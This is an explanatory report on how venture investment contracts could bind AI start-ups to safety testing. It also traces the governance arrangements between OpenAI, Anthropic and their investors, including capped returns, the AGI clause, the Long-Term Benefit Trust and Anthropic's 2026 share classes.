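An investor who wants a company to test or change its product needs a legally enforceable agreement from the company. Term sheets are mostly non-binding, so the requirement has to go into the contracts that lawyers draft afterwards. Those contracts already contain about ten kinds of clause that could include it. These clauses give rights to investors, but not to the people the product might hurt.

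According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026), most US venture deals start from free model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an industry body. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* lists five contracts. The stock purchase agreement records the sale and the company's warranties. The certificate of incorporation sets out the rights that come with the shares. The investors' rights agreement covers information and covenants, and the voting agreement determines who sits on the board. The fifth restricts how founders sell their shares.

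UK Private Capital, formerly the BVCA, publishes a similar set of documents for British investors. Investors and law firms wrote it for Series A rounds, and UK Private Capital considers it unsuitable for seed deals, which usually use shorter documents. A seed investor may therefore have to put a safety promise in a separate letter.

### Ten clauses and their safety versions

For a product like the companion chatbot in the earlier example, the clauses might work as follows.

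| Clause | Possible safety version | Who can enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The company has disclosed every serious injury linked to its product and every failed safety test | Investors, often only with the lead investor's consent | Damages |
| Condition before closing | An outside tester reports that the chatbot meets an agreed standard | The fund | It keeps its money |
| Covenant | The company repeats the test whenever it changes its AI model | Investors | Court order or damages |
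| Information right | The company reports any death or serious injury within three days | Larger investors | Court order to hand over the information |
| Protective provision | The company needs consent to admit users under 18 | A majority of the investors' class of shares | Court order stopping the change |
| Board or observer seat | A person with safety expertise sees all test results | The investor that fills the seat | A director can vote, an observer can only object |
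| Money released in stages | The second payment depends on a second test | The investor that owes the money | It withholds the payment |
| Limit on use of proceeds | The company spends none of the money on a teenage version until that version passes | Investors | Court order or damages |
| Side letter | The company answers one fund's safety questions every year | That fund | Court order or damages |
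| Right to be bought out | The company buys back the fund's shares if it drops the agreed tests | The fund | The price of its shares |

### Conditions and warranties

A safety condition that must be met before closing is the easiest to enforce, because the fund only has to keep its money. It often doesn't need to be written into the contract. According to NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), the parties usually sign on the day the deal closes, and until then everyone can back out. A written condition matters when they sign before a safety test is finished.

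The BVCA's *Subscription Agreement*, the model British contract, lists conditions for closing that include board approvals, accounts and directors' insurance. The investors can waive any of them. If a safety test were added to the list, a fund eager to close could waive it just as easily. The test would also cover only the product as it was when tested.

A warranty works mainly by making founders disclose information. The company states that certain facts are true and lists the exceptions in a separate schedule. According to a footnote in the NVCA agreement, venture investors want good information and don't expect to sue over honest statements that turn out to be wrong. If a warranty covers complaints about self-harm, a founder who might have dodged the question on a call has to disclose them or sign a false statement.

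The standard wording would not cover many harms. In the model US contract, the company warrants that it isn't breaking any law "the violation of which would have a Material Adverse Effect", which the contract defines by damage to the company's own business and finances. The company could leave undisclosed a violation that injures people but costs it little. A safety warranty therefore needs its own definition of serious harm, based on what happens to the people affected.

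An investor should also settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the company warrants something only "to its knowledge", the founders can plead ignorance of complaints they never read. The US model contract lets the parties list extra employees whose knowledge counts for the warranties on intellectual property and AI. The investor could add whoever handles abuse reports to that list and apply it to the safety warranty too.

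Suing over a false warranty is seldom worthwhile. Under the BVCA model, an investor needs the consent of the lead investor or a majority to bring a claim. The suggested time limit is 18 months, and investors can't recover more than they invested, apart from legal costs. These limits don't apply in cases of fraud. If Character.AI's investors had used these terms for the deal announced in March 2023, their time to claim would have run out around September 2024, a month before Megan Garcia sued the company.

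The damages would also come from a company that the investor partly owns. If a fund with 20% of the shares wins $10 million, its stake falls in value by about $2 million.

### Promises about the future

Warranties describe the company at signing, while covenants govern what it does later. NVCA's model investors' rights agreement (2025) has an optional cybersecurity covenant that a lawyer could adapt for safety. Within 180 days, the company must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to identify its sensitive data, limit access to it, assess the risks, put safeguards in place and train its staff. A safety version would require the company to identify the people its product could seriously harm, test for those harms, add safeguards and train the staff who handle reports of harm.

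The optional anti-bribery covenant in the same agreement is a stronger model. The company must stop and remedy any violations it knows of, answer investors' questions about compliance, and tell them promptly about enforcement action. Investors are evidently willing to police some kinds of wrongdoing by contract. The British shareholders' agreement has similar promises. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) lists the subjects that the latest edition added or updated, which are bribery, money laundering, tax evasion, sanctions, governance and financial policies, but not product safety.

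A company that is short of cash can argue that a test was not commercially reasonable, so a safety covenant should name the test, the event that triggers it and the deadline. A covenant also gives the investor a better remedy than a warranty. Under the British model, a party can ask a court to order the company to keep a covenant, but can claim only damages for a false warranty.

The US agreement also commits the company to adopting a list of governance policies. These include whistleblower programmes, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* (2025). Such programmes could help with safety, because employees usually see a product's failures first. But the board can later drop any policy on the list.

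**Information rights.** Under NVCA's model, larger investors receive reports on money and share ownership: yearly accounts, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and a budget. They can also inspect the books and question the officers, but the company doesn't have to create new documents for them or reveal what it considers confidential. A safety version has to require the company to write an incident report, since one may not exist. Until the company lists its shares, investors under this model also give up their right under Delaware law to inspect its records, so they probably won't see anything they haven't negotiated for.

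An investor that learns of a danger must keep the information confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and may use it only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. The parties could add an exception for reports to a regulator, or require the company to make those reports itself. The investor's information rights end when the company lists its shares, by which time the company may have far more users.

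Companies are most likely to refuse a safety report to corporate investors, even though these investors often have their own safety reviewers. The US model contract lets a company withhold information from investors that compete with it. The British one now has optional wording that lets the board restrict what strategic investors see.

**Limits on use of proceeds.** For funds that raise money under two government tax schemes, the British model includes an optional clause that bars the company from using their money to buy other businesses or repay debts. A ban on spending investors' money on a teenage version of a chatbot would be just as easy to write, but it would fail if the company had other income. A company with $50 million from investors and $10 million from customers could pay for the teenage version out of the $10 million. Similarly, a requirement to spend $5 million on safety would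 not increase safety spending if the company already planned to spend that much.

**Side letters.** A side letter is a separate agreement between the company and one investor. It suits a fund whose limited partners expect safety reports that the other investors don't care about. The other investors will normally learn of it, because the US model requires the company to disclose such letters. The fund should sign it alongside the main contracts or have them refer to it, because the British subscription agreement cancels earlier arrangements on the same subject, which could include a side letter.

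### Votes, seats and staged payments

Protective provisions usually cover financial decisions, such as issuing new shares or selling the company. An investor could add a few product decisions, such as admitting children or removing a safety filter. A general veto over "harmful" releases would be unworkable, because the company would need permission for every update. Even a narrow veto doesn't oblige investors to refuse, and they will probably consent to admitting teenagers if they expect it to make the company more valuable.

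A director can raise a danger at board meetings and vote on the response, but other directors can outvote her. She generally owes her duties to the company and its shareholders, and she can't warn the public about what she hears. An observer has no vote. Under NVCA's model terms, she receives the board's papers, but the company can exclude her to protect trade secrets, highly confidential information or legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice private. Companies often have lawyers investigate serious incidents, so she could be excluded from the most important discussion. The contract could entitle her to the facts and test results even when the legal advice stays private.

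Observer rights, or access to technical information that isn't public, can lead the US government to review a foreign investment on national security grounds. Some foreign funds therefore accept only financial information. They could also have an outside tester tell them whether the product passed, without sharing the details.

Staged payments let a fund enforce conditions after closing by withholding the next payment, without going to court. Foley & Lardner gives the example of a $10 million round in which the investor pays half at once and half when the company reaches a milestone, such as a revenue target or a drug approval. The NVCA added wording for such deals to its model contract in October 2025. Staged deals are common in the life sciences, where a public regulator decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Most AI products have no such regulator, so the contract would have to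 name the tester, the test and the pass mark.

Vague milestones cause disputes, and Foley & Lardner reports that disputes have grown as technology start-ups adopt these deals. An optional clause in the new wording turns an investor's preferred shares into ordinary ones if the investor misses a required payment. A fund that refused to pay because of an unclear test result could lose its special rights if a court decided that the company had passed, so it might pay to be safe. A company that fails a test can also run out of money before it fixes the problem, which puts pressure on everyone to accept a doubtful result. The model contract therefore includes fallbacks, and an article on the legal site Mondaq mentions partial payments, extensions and a period for renegotiation.

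The fund may also judge a safety test more or less strictly depending on the share price. Suppose it has agreed to pay a second $5 million at the original price. If the shares have doubled, the payment buys $10 million of stock, so the fund will want to overlook a failed test. If the shares have halved, it buys only $2.5 million of stock, so the fund will look for a reason to call the test a failure. An outside tester whose decision binds both sides removes most of this temptation, provided the fund can't waive the result.

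A right to be bought out lets the fund leave if the company abandons its safety commitments. A young company has usually spent the money by then, and company law limits share buy-backs that would leave creditors unpaid. If the contract sets the price at what the fund paid, the fund won't use the right once the shares have risen. A buy-out also doesn't help the product's users, because the company loses an investor that cared about safety and has less cash left to compensate anyone it injures.

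### What the standard AI warranties cover

The US and British model contracts now both include warranties about AI. The US warranties grew out of worries about confidentiality. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) reported that investors wanted to know whether companies had controls to stop staff exposing confidential information through AI tools. The NVCA's October 2024 purchase agreement includes an optional paragraph on AI. *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), a guide by Orrick, a law firm that helped draft the British documents, quotes the same wording on compliance from the latest edition of the NVCA agreement. The British warranties date from February 2025.

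| Subject | NVCA | BVCA |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Tools that generate content from prompts | All AI, including machine learning |
| Law and licences | The company follows both when it uses the tools | The company follows both, with an optional mention of the EU AI Act |
| Secrets | No sensitive information goes into tools that train on it | No specific AI warranty |
| Ownership of output | The company hasn't used the tools in a way it believes would weaken its ownership | Left to the general warranties on intellectual property |
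| Training data | Left to the general warranties | The company follows the licence terms, including for data collected from websites |
| Bias, risk and harm | Not covered | The company has and follows appropriate policies to prevent them, with human oversight |
| Explaining decisions | Not covered | The company keeps records that could explain its AI's decisions to a regulator |

For the start-up described earlier, whose software wrongly rejects job applicants, the US paragraph would cover the code its engineers wrote with an AI assistant but not the rejections. A British investor would get a statement about the company's policies against unfair results.

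Under the British wording, the company warrants that it has "implemented, and complies with, appropriate policies and procedures" to ensure that its AI systems do not produce biased results, pose a risk or cause harm. This is weaker than Orrick's description, which says the wording requires the systems themselves to meet that standard. If the company had sensible policies and followed them, and the software still rejected qualified people, the company would probably not be in breach. An investor who wants a promise about results has to add one, for example that the software passed a named test for bias in the past three months.

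The optional limit to what the company knows applies to the statement that the company complies with AI law, but not to the statement about harm. Founders can still negotiate one for the harm statement. Investors also can't claim for a breach that arises only because a law changed after signing, which matters because most AI law is new.

Read literally, the model warranties require a company to have policies ensuring that its AI does not "pose a risk to any individual", which few products could achieve. Orrick considers the warranties too extensive and advises founders to negotiate them, but suggests their time may be better spent on disclosure. An investor interested in safety should welcome disclosure, because a frank list of known problems is more useful than a narrower warranty with no exceptions.

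Model wording shows what lawyers expect investors to ask for, but signed contracts may differ. The US paragraph is optional, and companies rarely publish their venture contracts. Orrick reports that AI warranties have become normal in company acquisitions. Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* includes one from merger agreements involving JFB Construction Holdings. That warranty covers licences and the ownership of intellectual property, and it excuses any breach that wouldn't seriously hurt the company.

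It is hard to tell how often venture contracts include clauses on responsible AI or ESG. The EIF's 2019 survey counted firms with an ESG policy, but a firm can have one without writing it into its contracts.

### What a safety condition costs

Suppose a fund offers $50 million for 20% of a company if the product passes an outside safety test. A rival offers $50 million for 22.2% with no conditions. The fund's offer values the company at $250 million, including the new money, so giving up the extra 2.2% would cost the founders about $5.5 million. They will choose the rival if the test is so strict that they expect it to cost them more than that.

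The cost includes the risk of failing the test. Suppose the test and the repairs cost the founders $2 million. If the company fails, the fund withdraws, and the founders have to raise money from investors who have heard about the failure, which costs them another $30 million. Their expected cost is $2 million plus $30 million times the chance of failing, which reaches $5.6 million when that chance is about 12%. Founders who think their chance of failing is lower than that will take the fund's offer, and the rest will go to the rival.

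The fund would therefore end up with the safer companies and the rival with the more dangerous ones. This protects the fund's money, but a dangerous company still gets its $50 million. The public benefits mainly when a company fixes its product to pass.

A fund can make a strict test more acceptable to founders by making failure less costly. If the fund keeps its offer open while the company fixes the problems and retakes the test, failing might cost the founders $10 million instead of $30 million. They would then accept up to about a 36% chance of failing. The fund could also pay for the test and keep the result confidential, but then users would not be warned if the founders raised money elsewhere.

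What the founders will accept also depends on how much they think the company is worth. If they expect it to be worth $1 billion, losing the extra 2.2% would cost them $22 million, so they would accept a much stricter test to keep those shares. A fund competing for an optimistic founder can therefore ask for more safety work than you would expect from the $5.6 million figure.

The condition also costs the fund money. Without the test, the fund could have asked for 22.2% of the company instead of 20%. If the 20% stake is worth $50 million, the fund gives up $5.6 million of shares, which makes financial sense only if the test cuts the chance of losing the whole stake by at least about 11 percentage points. A fund that wants the test mainly to protect users is spending its limited partners' money on them. Funds that agreed to ask for the same test, as they might with the shared questions described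 earlier, would have to consider competition law.

### Who gets the damages and who can waive the clause

The main weakness of these clauses is that they protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Damages for breach of contract compensate the suing party for its own loss. If a chatbot company breaks its promise to test and harms hundreds of teenagers, but its shares hold their value, the investors have almost no loss to recover. The families can sue the company for their injuries, as Garcia did, but they can't enforce the promise to test. The BVCA model excludes claims by outsiders, and investors who sue divide the damages among themselves.

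Investors can also waive a safety condition. Suppose skipping a test would let a company launch early and earn an extra $20 million, at an expected cost of $100 million to other people. A fund with 20% of the shares would gain $4 million by agreeing to skip the test if the company never had to pay for the harm. If the company had to pay for all of it, the fund would lose $16 million and insist on the test. The fund therefore has a reason to waive the condition unless lawsuits or regulators would make the company pay for the harm.

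Even an investor who cares about the harm may be unable to stop others from waiving a safety condition. Under the British model, the company and either the lead investor or a majority can change the contract, but they need a party's consent to remove a right expressly given to it. A small investor should therefore have the safety right written in its own name. Later funding rounds also put the right at risk, because new investors often replace the old agreements with their own. If a fund owns 20% and buys no more shares while the company sells 20% in each of two further rounds, its stake falls to 12.8% and it has less say over the new terms.

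Lawyers could write the contract so that outsiders can enforce the company's safety promise. The US investors' rights agreement already gives a similar right to the banks that manage a stock market listing. They aren't party to the agreement, but they can enforce its requirement that shareholders hold their shares for a period after the listing. An investment contract could let an independent trustee sue the company if it skipped a test, and could require the trustee's consent to any waiver. The company could also promise to pay a fixed sum into a fund for victims if it broke the safety promise, though an English court might refuse to enforce a sum that was out of all proportion to the interest it protected.

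Founders would resist giving an outsider the power to sue them, and would weigh that risk against what a rival's offer would cost them, whether $5.6 million or some other amount. A less burdensome option is for the fund to restrain itself by requiring a vote of its full investment committee, with written reasons, before the partner in charge of the deal waives a safety clause. It can also promise its limited partners a yearly list of every waiver. They couldn't reverse a waiver, but they could read the list before deciding whether to invest in the firm's next fund.

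## What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with their investors

The unusual terms at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly restrict the investors, whereas the contract clauses described so far let investors hold a company to its safety promises. The founders feared that shareholders would push their companies to put profit ahead of safety, and investors accepted the restrictions so that they could invest. OpenAI's investors have since got rid of most of the restrictions. Anthropic's founders strengthened their control when the company listed its shares in November 2026.

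### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which can take donations but can't sell shares. In March 2019 it set up a company under the charity's control to raise money. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. Later investors, including Microsoft, accepted lower caps. Early backers included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

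OpenAI advised investors, in a box in its operating agreement, to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that the company might never make a profit, and that its duty to the charity's mission came before any obligation to make one.

A cap on returns can make investors more careful. Suppose investors can collect no more than $100 billion in total. A cautious plan is certain to earn them that much, while a reckless plan has a 60% chance of earning $500 billion and a 40% chance of destroying the company. Without the cap, the reckless plan has an expected return of $300 billion, so investors would choose it. With the cap, its expected return falls to $60 billion, so they would choose the cautious plan.

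The cap has this effect only if the company could plausibly earn more than the cap allows, which seemed unlikely in 2019. *The Economist* later reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years. OpenAI removed them in October 2025. By then Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion return its executives had projected in 2023, so OpenAI removed the caps at about the time they might have started to limit investors' returns.

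### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people can. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The contract also barred Microsoft from trying to build AGI itself.

In principle, the clause denied a commercial partner access to the most dangerous technology. But OpenAI could still have sold that technology to other customers, so the public's protection depended on the charity's board. The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft would have lost its main return on the partnership if OpenAI had declared AGI.

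According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. A model that could help someone build a weapon but earned little money would not have met that test.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause in their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declares AGI, a panel of independent experts must now verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and, subject to safety guardrails, now include models built after AGI, which the original clause excluded. Microsoft may also pursue AGI on its own.

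### Investors and the dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's charity could fire the chief executive without asking investors. When they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

The investors had no vote on the decision to remove Altman. Reuters reported that some of them explored suing the directors, but a lawsuit looked weak because they had agreed in writing that the mission came first. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor, publicly called for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, another venture firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so employees who demanded Altman's return were also protecting a large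 payment to themselves.

The investors won without using any contractual right. Microsoft had more influence than the venture firms because it was ready to hire OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move there, which would have left the board with little to govern.

An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of AI safety. This is compatible with Tasha McCauley's testimony about the GPT-4 review, since what a chief executive tells directors about safety can make them lose trust in him.

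### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company and remove the cap on returns within two years. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and would have struggled to repay them. In turn, it asked investors not to fund certain rivals, including Anthropic.

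The next round had a tighter deadline. In March 2025 a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion, but SoftBank could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, because they expected to need far more money than investors would provide under a cap. The conditions still made it harder for the charity's board to refuse. If the directors had decided the old structure was safer, they would have had to give up $20 billion and perhaps repay billions more.

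In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the charity would keep a large shareholding but lose control of the company. In May 2025 it decided to leave the charity in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have sued to block the plan.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

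OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to profits above the caps for about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises steeply. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. SoftBank then paid the remainder of its commitment.

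In return for not opposing the plan, the attorneys general obtained several promises:

- **Control of the board.** The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- **Power to stop a release.** The Safety and Security Committee, which could already delay a release, belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- **Mission before money.** On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

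The last promise is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors to balance the two. It is also the strongest safety term in any of OpenAI's funding arrangements, and public officials, not investors, obtained it.

The promises depend on people who have reasons not to use their powers. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director only of the Foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

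Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, is more sceptical. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and that Altman selected the current board. Fried doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but argues that a structure has to work for decades, under directors who have not yet been chosen.

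Investors expect OpenAI to list its shares, and the terms could change again if it does. Fried suggests OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure lowers the price buyers will pay for the shares. Investors would then be pressing the charity a second time to give up some control in exchange for capital.

### Anthropic's early backers

Some of Anthropic's first investors were concerned about AI risk before they invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on it for years, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, FTX and its trading firm. Bankman-Fried also described AI as a serious danger.

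It isn't publicly known whether Tallinn asked for any contractual right over safety. Tallinn told a reporter in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that backing one also increased the number of companies building powerful AI.

FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to buyers that included a state-owned fund from Abu Dhabi. If the shares had carried votes, Anthropic would have gained voting shareholders it hadn't chosen.

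Amazon and Google accepted the same restriction on their larger stakes, but venture investors got a seat on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one of seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. An unpublished agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered safety. The investors' remaining right in the charter was financial, protecting some of them from dilution if the company issued certain shares without their director's approval.

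### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted a body that could resist investors but wouldn't profit from doing so, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to draft the design as Anthropic's lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that elects directors. At first the Trust could elect one of five, and this was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. By 2026 it could elect four of seven. It also gets advance notice of certain decisions, which, according to loops, include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

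Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a goal, the development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, rather than serve named beneficiaries such as a family's children. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need for that goal, but it may withhold some material, such as customers' confidential data. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term and needs the other trustees' approval to serve another.

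The drafters also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects shareholders. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the Trust without knowing the size of that majority, because a few large investors might easily reach it. Anthropic published the trust agreement only in October 2026, with the documents for its listing.

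### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a way out

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that Anthropic's Trust is workable because there is a way out of it. The paper compares the Trust with the arrangement at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and it couldn't easily remove them.

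In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, and several US states sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. It later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

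The paper's second example is OpenAI in 2023. The directors who fired Altman lost their seats, some safety researchers left, and Altman stayed. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors can't remove may go too far, hurt the investors and damage their own cause. They think Anthropic's trustees would be more careful because a supermajority of investors could remove them.

Three companies are very few to generalise from, and the costs in the Ben & Jerry's case are uncertain. Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 after it tried to buy another company's consumer health business, so the boycotts can't explain the whole loss. The argument also assumes that a guardian who goes "too far" is mistaken. Investors would be most likely to use their power to remove the trustees when doing so was most dangerous, such as when the trustees wanted to stop a model that would earn investors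 a fortune but might kill people.

### The 2026 charter

Anthropic changed the balance of power again for its stock market listing. In September 2026 it asked existing shareholders to approve voting control for its seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

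| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes most directors | No |
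| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

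The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and the Class F share lets them do that without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, so at the offering price of $83 that Anthropic (2026) announced, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million, a tiny fraction of the company. A founder who kept only that much would have less reason to chase profit and less to lose from a bad decision.

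Founders leave the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for misconduct, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) describes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need several years to replace the directors they elect. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

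Existing investors had reason to accept all this, since they wanted a listing that would let them sell and the founders were central to the company's value. Founder control hasn't generally hurt buyers of technology shares either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that US technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But companies strong enough to insist on such terms may have been better businesses anyway.

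### Who can enforce or overrule the Trust

An outside investor, or a group of them, can sue to enforce the trust agreement only with at least 10% of the voting power of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares". They must have held that much for a year and keep it until the case ends. Sharma points out that the 10% is calculated without the Trust's shares or the founders' Class F share. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold.

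Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by the size of a charitable fund that it describes as about 5% of the company. At least a third of them carry no votes. If the 10% threshold for suing applies only to the rest, meeting it would cost roughly $90 billion at the offering price, more than the $81 billion of shares in the whole public offering. Anyone who first invested in that offering would also have to wait until November 2027, so in practice only a coalition of very large funds could sue.

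Delaware's law on public benefit corporations gives shareholders an easier way to sue. Investors in a listed company can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose if they hold shares worth at least $2 million. But directors meet that duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could have made. People injured by the company's products can't sue this way unless they own shares.

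Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders can never reach a majority of the general vote without the founders. The power to remove the trustees, which Fried and Reiter described as a protection for investors, therefore seems to have passed largely to people who work at Anthropic.

This changes what would happen if Anthropic faced a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. The Trust could replace its four directors, and the new directors could fire the chief executive. OpenAI's employees reversed such a decision by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's could also join the founders and vote to overrule the Trust. That may protect against reckless trustees, but it leaves the Trust weakest against a chief executive whom the staff admire.

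### How much freedom the structure leaves

Experts disagree about whether the Trust will restrain anyone. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

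The trustees so far have mostly made their names outside AI. One of the Trust's five seats was empty in October 2026. The other four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Christiano, who has spent much of his career on AI safety, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024, and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

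A vacancy on the company's board can reduce the Trust's formal power. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. Its directors then held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he could have decided a three-to-three vote on delaying a model.

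Because of the Trust's majority, Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is exempt from some ordinary checks, including the requirement for a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the company's nominating committee. A separate safety and risk committee has two members, both elected by the Trust. One is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the other is a former White House official.

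Public benefit status permits directors to turn down profit more than it requires them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis draws a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept a very high offer, whatever they thought of Musk, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

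Anthropic has already held back commercially in some cases. In its prospectus, it says it has not built image and video generators, although they would sell, because it wants the computing power for research and safety. More recently, Amodei announced a six-week delay on November 30. Managers made both decisions themselves, so neither shows whether the Trust could restrain them.

### Have investors ever limited the founders?

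These cases suggest that when AI companies and their investors agree on safety terms, the founders have usually asked for them, and the terms usually limit the investors. Google's 2014 purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind fits this pattern, since DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never said who sat on the board, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

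The clearest exception was the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and said openly that it wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, the year Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board. She was one of the directors who fired Altman. Open Philanthropy, which expected no financial return, thus gained more direct power over safety than the investors who later put in billions, though OpenAI was still a charity and much smaller in 2017.

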